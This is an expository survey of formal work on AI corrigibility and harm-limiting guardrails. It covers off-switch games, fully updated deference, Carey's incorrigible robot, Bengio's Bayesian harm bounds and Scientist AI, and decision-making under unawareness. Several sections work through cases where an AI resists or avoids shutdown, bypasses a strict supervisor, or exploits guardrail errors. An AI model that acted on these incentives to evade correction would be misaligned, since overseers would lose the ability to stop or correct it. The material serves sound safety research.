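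The robot should defer for longer if a mistake would be worse. Suppose a bad action loses 100 instead of 10. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, while deferring is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 100 = 8.05. The robot should now defer until it is about 98.9% sure.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. Someone who errs 10% of the time when U is 10 or −10 would err about 1.2% of the time when it is 20 or −20. But the robot should not defer to just anyone. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler cannot judge its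 driving.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove the assumptions about bell curves and about how people err. They represent a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Whatever the robot believes about U, its best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the person's reliability in each case. Deferring is worth

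P(good) × P(allowed | good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed | bad) × average loss.

Blocking good actions and allowing bad ones can have very different effects, and a confident robot may have more reason to bypass a strict supervisor than a lax one. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that its action is good, and gains and losses are again 10. Acting alone is then worth 9 on average. A strict supervisor who stops 99% of bad actions but also 10% of good ones makes deferring worth 8.545, so the robot should act alone. A lax supervisor who allows 99% of good actions and half of the bad ones makes deferring worth 9.155, so the robot should defer.

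Asking may also take time or effort. In the table, a robot that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 by deferring to a person who never makes mistakes, so it would act alone if the time or effort of asking outweighed that gain. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if communication carries a penalty, a robot that is certain of a person's utility never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

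Benavoli and colleagues also simulated robots that learned a person's preferences from 30 imperfect comparisons between options. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's utility never deferred to the person. They conclude that developers should not build such systems with models that don't account for uncertainty in their estimates.

Making a robot less certain than its evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence.

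### The problem of fully updated deference

The main objection to relying on uncertainty is that an agent can learn what people want and then have no further reason to defer. The standard statement of this objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) describes it as a reply by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the Berkeley research group of Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game.

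Suppose an AI is pursuing one goal when it sees its programmers reaching for the off switch. It concludes that this goal is wrong and that one of two others, equally likely, must be right. It believes its programmers know which one. If it shuts down, they will pursue the right goal themselves, though less effectively than it could. The options might be worth the following amounts, where 100 is the best possible result.

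| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Pursue a compromise between the two goals | 30 |
| Shut down and leave the matter to people | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right, then pursue it | 100 |

If the AI had only the first two options, it would shut down. The third gives it a reason to resist as soon as it foresees that it could learn more. The prospect of learning was a reason for an agent to delay an irreversible project, but here the irreversible step is the shutdown, because the AI cannot use new information once it is off. Expecting to learn therefore makes it more cautious about choosing a goal but less willing to defer to people.

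The original game leaves out this third option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. In their game, a robot that is 60% sure the action is good gets 5.0 on average by deferring to a person who errs one time in ten. If it could instead find out for certain, it would average 6.

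Arbital points out that an AI designed to believe it cannot learn the right goal by observation would have no reason to defer to people. It would defer only if it thought their behaviour depended on that goal, and it could learn from anything that did. If it believed that nothing it could observe was informative, it would average over the possible goals and behave as if that average were its fixed goal.

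*The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes that deference depends on whether an agent is well calibrated and whether it can get the same information elsewhere. It conjectures that, in practice, agents usually treat their goals as settled, though it acknowledges rival views. If that conjecture is right, the off-switch result would apply only to unusual systems.

### Sure and right, or sure and wrong

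A defender of the off-switch approach can reply that an agent that is sure of its goal, and correct about it, loses nothing by acting. If U really is 10, acting yields 10, while deferring to a person who errs one time in ten yields only 9 on average. *The Veto Variable* cites supporting work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they want can serve them better than one that simply obeys. Arbital partly agrees, saying that if programmers knew how to build an AI whose learning would reliably lead it to the right values, they could let it learn and act freely.

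An agent can become sure of its goal and still be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and not acting 0. A robot is 95% sure that an action is good, but such actions are good only half of the time. The robot will act, because it calculates that acting is worth 9 and that deferring to a person who errs one time in ten is worth 8.5. In fact, acting is worth 0 on average, and deferring would have been worth 4.

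*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a robot can ignore people even while it is uncertain, if none of the possibilities it considers is correct. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one whose value depends on the person's preferences. The person is equally likely to have either of two sets of preferences. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function.

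| Person's preferences | True value of the risky action | Its value according to the faulty robot |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 2 | 2 |
| Second set | −50 | 54 |

The faulty robot does not know which preferences the person has, but it calculates that the risky action is better in either case, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the person has the second set of preferences, which leads to a loss of 50. These losses outweigh the gains in the other cases, so the robot's expected value is about −1 at best.

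An off switch doesn't help if a faulty robot can choose whether to obey it. Carey notes that a wrong prior can also lead a robot to disobey. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues assume that the robot's beliefs about the person's preferences are correct given the evidence, and these errors break that assumption. More observation won't necessarily fix the errors, because Bayes's rule can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that started at zero.

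Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for such errors. The robot obeys for a while and tests whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still fail afterwards. It treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot's predictions seem perfect, but when it starts choosing for itself, it always takes the bad one.

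A programmer could instead hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot may find a way to avoid situations where the person can tell it to shut down. A large reward for shutting down would remove this motive, but a working robot would then shut down too and achieve nothing. If the programmer instead compensated the robot for exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down, it would still avoid the switch for a small benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

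Carey therefore recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot should have a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible, but his paper does not provide one.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proposes a source of deference other than uncertainty about the goal. It proves that, across a broad class of problems, no single reward function can make an agent meet all five criteria that Soares and colleagues set for accepting correction. It instead proposes giving the agent several objectives in strict order of priority, with the safety objectives first. Such an agent would not need to be unsure of its task to accept shutdown.

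### When the robot knows something the person does not

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that the robot's best choice may then be to act without asking, even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, but the robot does not. The robot has a piece of code and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

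| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. Agreeing yields an average of −1 for a person with version 1.0, who should refuse, and 2 for a person with version 2.0, who should agree. This plan is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The best plan is for the robot to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The robot then sometimes runs legacy code on the wrong system, but that mistake loses only 1. In return, the person knows that any question concerns modern code, and agrees only when the version is 2.0. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

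When one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, nothing is lost if the better-informed side makes every decision. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, Garber and colleagues find that the robot can ask less often after the person is given more information, and more often after the robot itself is given more. Their example of the second effect is an assistant that fixes bugs for a programmer.

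| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice programmer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert programmer | −4 | −1 | 2 |

The programmer knows their own skill, and the robot sees only the number of bugs. If the robot cannot tell "some" from "many", it should ask only when there are few bugs, because acting without asking is good on average in the other cases. If it can tell them apart, it should also ask when there are some bugs, because an expert would refuse. With this better knowledge, the robot asks in two-thirds of cases instead of one-third.

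In these games, the robot serves the person better on average by acting without asking, so its behaviour is not necessarily a fault. Garber and colleagues consider it a concern when the payoffs leave out something the person cares about. They assume that asking carries no penalty and that the game lasts one round, and they do not establish how often such cases arise in practice.

Letting the robot send limited messages can make it ask less often, even if it had been acting alone because its questions carried too little information. In the following example, adapted from theirs, the robot sees which of three tasks it faces, and the person knows which of four equally likely situations they are in.

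| Person's situation | Task 1 (10% of cases) | Task 2 (10%) | Task 3 (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | −100 | −1.25 |
| B | −100 | 50 | −1.25 |
| C | −100 | −100 | 2 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 12.5 |

If the robot cannot tell which task it faces, it should always ask. The person agrees only in situation D, where every task is worth doing, and the average is 7.5.

If the robot can attach one of two messages to its question, its best plan is to use one for task 1 and the other for task 2, where a mistake would be very harmful, and to do task 3 without asking. The average rises to 9.9, but the robot asks in only 20% of cases. It could still always ask by using the same message for tasks 2 and 3, but the person would then be less sure what the message meant, and the average would be 9.75. (Garber and colleagues use a payoff of 1.25 instead of 2 for task 3 in situation C, which makes these two plans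 equally good.) With a third message, the robot can identify every task, so it can go back to always asking, and the average rises to 10.4.

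## Can uncertainty between theories be turned into a limit on harm?

A robot that asks before it acts depends on a person who can judge the action. Developers also want an automatic check, because people cannot review everything a fast system does. A guardrail is a program that estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. But several theories of the world may fit the evidence and imply different probabilities of harm for the same action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* whether a guardrail can limit the true probability of harm when nobody knows which theory is correct.

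### How an average can hide a danger

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise a reactor's temperature. The guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. Three theories of the reaction fit the data so far.

| | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability of the theory | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Probability of harm if the theory is true | 1% | 2% | 60% |

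Averaging over the theories gives a probability of harm of 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.043. This is below the 5% limit, so the guardrail allows the change. But if theory C is true, the probability of harm is 60%, twelve times the limit.

An expected-utility maximiser would still use the average probability of harm, 4.3%, and could account for the danger by giving harm a large negative utility. If the change gains 10 units and harm loses 1,000, the expected value is 10 − 0.043 × 1,000 = −33, so the agent should refuse. But this calculation depends on the accuracy of the posterior, and the probability of harm under the true theory could be higher than 4.3%. Bengio and colleagues want an upper limit on that probability.

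### The most alarming plausible theory

For the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues search for the theory that gives the highest probability of harm among those that the evidence still leaves plausible. If the search included every theory, the guardrail would block almost everything, because there is usually some far-fetched theory on which an action would be disastrous. They prove two main results, one for independent data and one for data that depend on earlier events.

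For the first result, let τ be a theory, τ* the true theory, D the data, x the proposed action and its circumstances, and H = 1 the event that harm occurs. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The guardrail picks the theory τ′ with the highest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D),

which is the theory's posterior multiplied by the probability of harm it predicts. With probability 1, there is some number of observations N after which

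P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ′, D).

With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm does not understate the danger. This result requires a finite or countably infinite list of distinct theories that includes the true one with a prior above zero. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior, so any theory with a higher product must predict at least as much harm.

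The theorem does not give a value for N, so people using the guardrail cannot tell whether it has enough data. Independence is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

The second result drops the independence assumption and holds from the start. Let δ be the acceptable probability that the guarantee ever fails, and let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory. The designer chooses a cut-off α below δ × P(τ*). The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

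P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ highest P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) among the theories kept.

The proof relies on the fact that a gambler playing fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. For the same reason, misleading evidence has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever cutting the true theory's posterior to a twentieth of its prior.

Suppose the three theories each started with a prior of 1/3 and δ is 0.05. The cut-off must be below 0.0167, so the designer picks 0.016. The plant now makes two more observations, each four times as likely under A and B as under C.

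| | Posterior of C | Average probability of harm | Limit from the first rule | Limit from the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.050 | 4.3% | 60% | 60% |
| After one observation | 0.013 | 2.1% | 60% | 2% |
| After two observations | 0.003 | 1.6% | 2% | 2% |

The guardrail first blocks the change and later allows it, although the threshold stays at 5%. An agent behind this guardrail is allowed to do more as evidence rules out the alarming theory. If C is true and the observations were bad luck, allowing the change is a serious mistake, but under the second rule the probability of ever making such a mistake is at most 5%.

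With independent data, the limit converges to the true probability of harm if that probability is above zero. If the action is perfectly safe, the true theory's product is zero, and an alarming theory with a tiny posterior can still set the limit. With dependent data, the limit may never tighten, because two theories can make the same predictions about everything the agent has observed and differ only about an action that nobody has tried.

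### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, which the agent could see. A hidden list determined which features paid, so there were 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible theories. If a reward exceeded a set level, the machine exploded and the game ended. The agent favoured arms with high expected rewards, which were also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 games of at most 25 choices each.

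With α close to 0, the second rule kept many theories and rejected almost all actions, so explosions were rare but reward was low. This happened even with a lenient threshold, because the guardrail tended to overestimate the danger. The first rule was similarly strict, although its assumptions did not hold in this test. With α close to 1, the second rule seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

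These results show a weakness in the guarantee. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001. The guardrail was therefore very strict at values of α that gave a strong guarantee, and it had no clear advantage over averaging at more permissive values. At large values of α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

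Limiting the risk of each action also doesn't keep the total risk of a series within the same limit. One guardrail in the test used the true theory, which it wouldn't normally know, and still allowed many explosions when the threshold was 10%. If every choice carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. With a threshold of 1%, it could reach 22%. To keep the risk over all 25 choices below 1%, the threshold would have to be about 0.04%.

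### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build caution into the agent itself instead of using a guardrail to check proposed actions. Their agent adds theories to its credal set, starting with the most probable, until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses a plan by maxmin expected utility over that set. The set changes as new evidence updates the posteriors. If β is 0.97, the agent running the chemical plant would include theory C at first and drop it after one more observation.

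Pessimism discourages an agent from trying unfamiliar things, as it does in other forms of reinforcement learning, so this agent has a mentor, which may be a person or a policy that designers already consider safe. At each step, the agent draws one theory of the world and one theory of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were true. The agent lets the mentor choose if that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero whatever it does.

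Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails at random, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half of the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except through an action the mentor chose, is at least

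1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of one particular theory. This theory matches the true one until E happens and then predicts no reward ever again. While E has not happened, no evidence can count against this theory relative to the truth. If it is among the leading theories, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

The designers do not need to describe E or even to have thought of it, but the agent's theories must be able to compute whether E has happened. β may also have to be extremely high. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999, and a β of 0.95 gives no guarantee.

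The agent avoids all unprecedented events, so it would be as reluctant to cause a harmless one as an accident. Observing a safe world for longer does not reduce this caution, because that evidence fits both theories equally well. The agent loses its caution about E only if E happens and rewards continue, which will usually require the mentor to cause E first. Learning therefore makes the agent more willing to take familiar kinds of action, but not unprecedented ones.

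Cohen and Hutter also say that the agent can be computed in practice only with very simple sets of theories. Their results about reward and asking the mentor hold only in the long run, so they do not limit how often the agent will need its mentor.

### Is the true theory on the list?

All these guarantees require the true theory to be among those the agent considers. If it isn't, the agent's beliefs may never settle under Bayes's rule. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a coin is fair but the agent considers only two biases, such as 60% and 40% heads. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, an unremarkable result for a fair coin, an agent that began with equal probabilities would be 98% sure of the 60% theory. As the tosses continue, it will swing between near-certainty in one theory and in the other forever.

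*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post about the harm bound, argues that this condition makes the guarantee circular. Checking the condition would require verifying that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The post accepts that the theorems are sound and says the paper states the condition openly.

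Designers can make the condition more plausible by including a vast range of theories, such as every theory that a computer program can express. But the prior of the true theory then becomes tiny. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to describe would start with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and the cut-off would have to be smaller still. The guardrail would have to keep extremely improbable theories, some of which would probably predict disaster from almost any action. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could greatly raise the true theory's starting probability. Even this does not help with theories nobody has thought of.

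The posterior must also be computable. The slot machine example had 1,024 theories, which a computer can check one by one, but a realistic system would have to estimate the posterior with a neural network. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects such estimates to improve with computing power, so more powerful systems could have tighter safety limits. He also warns that the estimates will contain errors, which an agent might learn to exploit.

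Another problem is how the system learns what counts as harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records it. The data cannot distinguish the two while the records are accurate. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block a first attempt to falsify the records, as long as falsifying them is harm under the true theory. After a successful falsification, the evidence would favour the wrong theory, the one that predicts what is recorded.

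### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI is a project to train a system that approximates a posterior over statements about the world. It is run by LawZero, a nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They worry mainly that a system rewarded for the effects of its answers may learn to steer the world, for example by telling people what they want to hear.

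The design has three parts:

- **Data.** The system labels most text as a claim that someone made. It treats the truth of the claim as a separate question, so it can learn from people's statements without adopting them.
- **Training.** The predictor's score depends only on how closely it matches the posterior for a fixed dataset. Training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer.
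- **Guardrail.** Separate software asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be if it released an answer and if it withheld it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more, the software withholds it.

A perfectly trained predictor would match the posterior, but training might produce an imperfect one that repeatedly understates the danger of the steps in a harmful plan. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm above a limit. The main theorem is

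P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training score, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem follows easily if C and R are small, so the argument depends on whether there is good reason to expect that. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reason that a serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that training does not directly favour them. They imagine a chatbot that can harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each user. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

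The authors present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But errors in neural networks often have a common cause. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation might miss it in every conversation, and the share of such predictors could be much closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not prove the claim.

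The 2026 theorem also protects against a different risk than the earlier harm bound does. Its guardrail uses the predictor's overall probability of harm, averaged over theories, so the reactor change would count as a 4.3% risk even if theory C were true. The theorem measures danger by the posterior too, so it addresses the risk that the predictor departs from the posterior, but not the risk that the posterior itself is badly wrong. The paper separately assumes that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total risk from a long series of answers within the limit.

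LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which goes further than the theorem. Training for accuracy may well discourage deception, but an accurate predictor can still help someone who wants to cause harm, and a strict guardrail will withhold some useful answers. The paper excludes deliberate misuse and honest mistakes due to limited data or computing power. It also provides no finished method for labelling the data and no experiments.

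*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* also objects to a 2025 version of the proposal, arguing that a predictor without goals can become part of an agent as soon as someone adds software that acts on its predictions, and that no theorem about training can prevent this. The 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work, and LawZero says its current research is moving in that direction.

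## What can an agent do about possibilities it has not thought of?

The safety guarantees for guardrails assume that the true theory is on the system's list. People also work from lists of possibilities, and these are often incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, describe a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth in Australia to control the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers two states, one in which the moth will eat the cactus and one in which it won't. It has not occurred to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. (The moth that Australians released in the 1920s did destroy the cactus, but some other introduced species turned out badly.)

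The conservationist's problem is unawareness, which differs from thinking that something is unlikely. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the moth will eat the cactus and a 10% chance that it won't. If she thought there was a 1% chance of harm to native plants, she could weigh that harm in her decision, and could raise the 1% if new evidence supported it. But she hasn't thought of the harm, so she has no probability to weigh or update. She doesn't give it a probability of zero either, since that would mean she was sure it won't happen.

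A credal set doesn't solve this problem. If the conservationist's probability that the moth will eat the cactus ranges from 0.5 to 0.95, every member of the set divides all its probability between the same two states. An ensemble of classifiers has the same limitation. Classifiers trained to recognise only cats, foxes and dogs may disagree about a photograph of a badger, which is a useful warning, but they may also all label it "dog" with high confidence.

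### Uncertainty about the list itself

Bradley and Drechsler (2013), in *Types of Uncertainty*, distinguish four things that an agent can be unsure about when it makes a decision.

| Type | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | Which state is the actual one | A cook can't tell whether an egg is rotten. |
| Option uncertainty | What an act would lead to in a given state | An umbrella might not keep its owner dry in the rain, because the wind could blow it inside out. |
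| Ethical uncertainty | How much a consequence is worth | A buyer knows everything about two sports cars except whether speed matters more than safety. |
| State space uncertainty | What the possible states are | Someone planning a walk on the beach has considered only the weather, and suspects that something else could spoil it. |

Decision theorists often try to reduce the other types to state uncertainty. The umbrella's owner could replace "rain" with a long list of states that specify the wind, the angle of the rain and the condition of the fabric. Each state would then determine whether the umbrella works, but the owner would have to assign probabilities to states they know very little about. Bradley and Drechsler argue that such conversions generally make the remaining uncertainty more severe.

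*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026) treats doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories as a third kind of uncertainty, alongside aleatoric and epistemic. (Fauriat discloses that Anthropic's Claude generated the paper's prose.) Its main argument is that a possibility outside the model doesn't widen the model's error bars, because they are calculated only from what the model includes. For example, banks' risk models before the 2008 financial crisis left out the possibility that mortgages would fail together across distant regions, rather than giving a wide range for its probability.

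Whether this is a third kind of uncertainty depends partly on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. Fauriat limits the term to quantities within the model, but it usually covers all missing knowledge, including missing categories. Under either definition, a low uncertainty score can't show that the categories are adequate.

An agent can sometimes tell from inside a model that its categories are inadequate, although Fauriat suggests otherwise. If every hypothesis on the list keeps predicting badly, the agent has reason to think that something is missing, even if it doesn't know what. Other people may know. In Fauriat's first example, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. Engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned about the cold the night before. Fauriat therefore recommends outside criticism and "pre-mortems", in which a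 team imagines that its plan has failed and looks for reasons.

### When a new possibility comes to mind

Bayes's rule doesn't cover the moment when an agent first thinks of a possibility, because it only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. If A and B are two rival possibilities that the agent had already considered, then

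P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P is the agent's probability function before the discovery and P⁺ is the one after it.

Suppose someone thinks that tonight's film at the local cinema is a thriller with probability 0.6 or a comedy with probability 0.4, and then realises that it could be a drama. If they give drama 0.2, reverse Bayesianism says that the other two must share the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of 3 to 2. Thriller gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and comedy gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If they later learn that the film isn't a drama, Bayes's rule takes them back to 0.6 and 0.4, which is why the approach is called "reverse". Reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

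Discovering a new possibility has lowered this person's confidence in their best guess from 60% to 48% and raised the entropy of their beliefs from 0.97 to 1.50 bits. If a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point, they should have guessed before the discovery and should abstain after it. Ordinary evidence can also make an agent less sure, but an agent that updates by Bayes's rule can't expect its entropy to rise on average. That guarantee doesn't cover the discovery of new possibilities. Discovery doesn't always reduce confidence, though. If drama deserved a probability of 0.95, the entropy would fall to 0.33 bits.

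Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism fails when the new possibility is evidence for one of the old ones. In one example, your partner claims to be working late, but you see them going into your best friend's house. You conclude that the two are probably having an affair rather than just friends. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. The party would explain the visit without an affair, so "just friends" should become more probable relative to "affair", but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio the same.

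The same problem arises when the agent divides old possibilities more finely. Suppose the filmgoer realises that the film's language could be simple or difficult. They think the cinema's owner prefers films with simple language, which they associate with thrillers. The new distinction gives them a reason to raise the probability of a thriller relative to a comedy, although nobody has told them anything about tonight's film.

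A defender of the rule could say that the filmgoer is only correcting careless reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that the filmgoer couldn't have made the inference before thinking about language. Another defence is that the agent first adds the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then updates on its significance. Steele and Stefánsson consider this artificial, because nothing happens between the two steps that would prompt an update. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but in his account the agent first revises its picture of what is possible and only then extends its probabilities to the new picture.

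Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule determines how beliefs should change when awareness grows. Reverse Bayesianism is still a reasonable default when the new possibility doesn't affect how likely the old ones are relative to each other, as in the drama example.

### Preparing for surprises

An agent can suspect that its list of possibilities is incomplete without knowing what is missing. It can represent this suspicion with a catch-all state, meaning "something I haven't thought of". A planner might give sunshine a probability of 0.4, cloud 0.4 and the catch-all 0.2.

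Bradley and Drechsler point out that an agent who adds a catch-all state for possibilities it has not thought of has no obvious way to choose that state's probability, and doesn't know what its acts would lead to in that state. Steele and Stefánsson are more optimistic, provided the catch-all covers only what the agent suspects it has missed, and not everything it has actually missed. The agent can then estimate the probability from its record in similar situations. If 3 of the last 20 introduced species had effects that nobody foresaw, 15% is a sensible starting point for the next one, although the agent must still decide which cases count as similar.

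An agent can also base the catch-all's utility on experience. Karni and Vierø (2014) show how an agent's choices could reveal the utility it gives to consequences it can't describe. They later suggest interpreting this utility as how much the agent likes surprises. Steele and Stefánsson object that an agent can have better grounds for this utility than taste, such as the past harm from unforeseen effects of new technologies.

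They apply this to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose it would be better than doing nothing by 20 units of utility on average over all the effects that planners have thought of, and the catch-all has a probability of 0.1. If the unforeseen effects would make geoengineering worse than doing nothing by 300 units on average, its expected advantage is

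0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 300 = −12.

The planners should then hold back, even if every effect they can name favours going ahead. This caution is consistent with maximising expected utility.

However, unawareness favours caution only when the unfamiliar option is expected to bring worse surprises than the cautious one. Doing nothing about a warming climate could also have effects that nobody has foreseen. If the surprises were equally bad either way, geoengineering would still be better by 0.9 × 20 = 18 units. With these numbers, planners should hold back only if they expect geoengineering's surprises to be worse by more than 180 units. Sometimes the prospect of surprise favours the unfamiliar option. One attraction of a film festival, for example, is the chance to discover a kind of film you didn't know existed.

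An agent that expects its awareness to grow also shouldn't expect its opinions to move in a particular direction. Steele and Stefánsson argue that its present probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, provided the only change is greater awareness. The planner who gives sunshine and cloud 0.4 each might think it equally likely to end up with 0.6 and 0.2 or with 0.2 and 0.6. These average to 0.4 each, so the planner is consistent, even though the ratio between sunshine and cloud is certain to change. By similar reasoning, an agent that predicts it would oppose geoengineering once it knew more should already oppose it.

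An agent that may later think of new possibilities has a reason to keep its options open, just as it does when it may get ordinary evidence. Bradley and Drechsler cite the economist David Kreps, who argued that people who expect unforeseen events show this by preferring flexibility. For example, a small trial of the moth on an island could reveal, before the damage became irreversible, that it eats native plants.

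### Does unawareness call for imprecise beliefs?

The utility of a catch-all is often little more than a guess. If the planners can say only that the unforeseen effects of geoengineering are between 300 units worse and 50 units better than those of doing nothing, the expected advantage of geoengineering ranges from −12 to 23. A planner who follows maxmin expected utility and counts doing nothing as a certain 0 chooses to do nothing, while maximality permits either option.

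Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, are debating whether this problem affects nearly every attempt to improve the world as a whole. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, June 2026) invited critiques of a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni and offered up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. DiGiovanni argues that anyone who cares equally about all the consequences of an act, however distant, is unaware of most of what matters. Such a person should therefore represent an act's value by a wide range, and will usually find that neither of two acts is better throughout the range. Other values, such as honesty or compassion, could still guide the choice.

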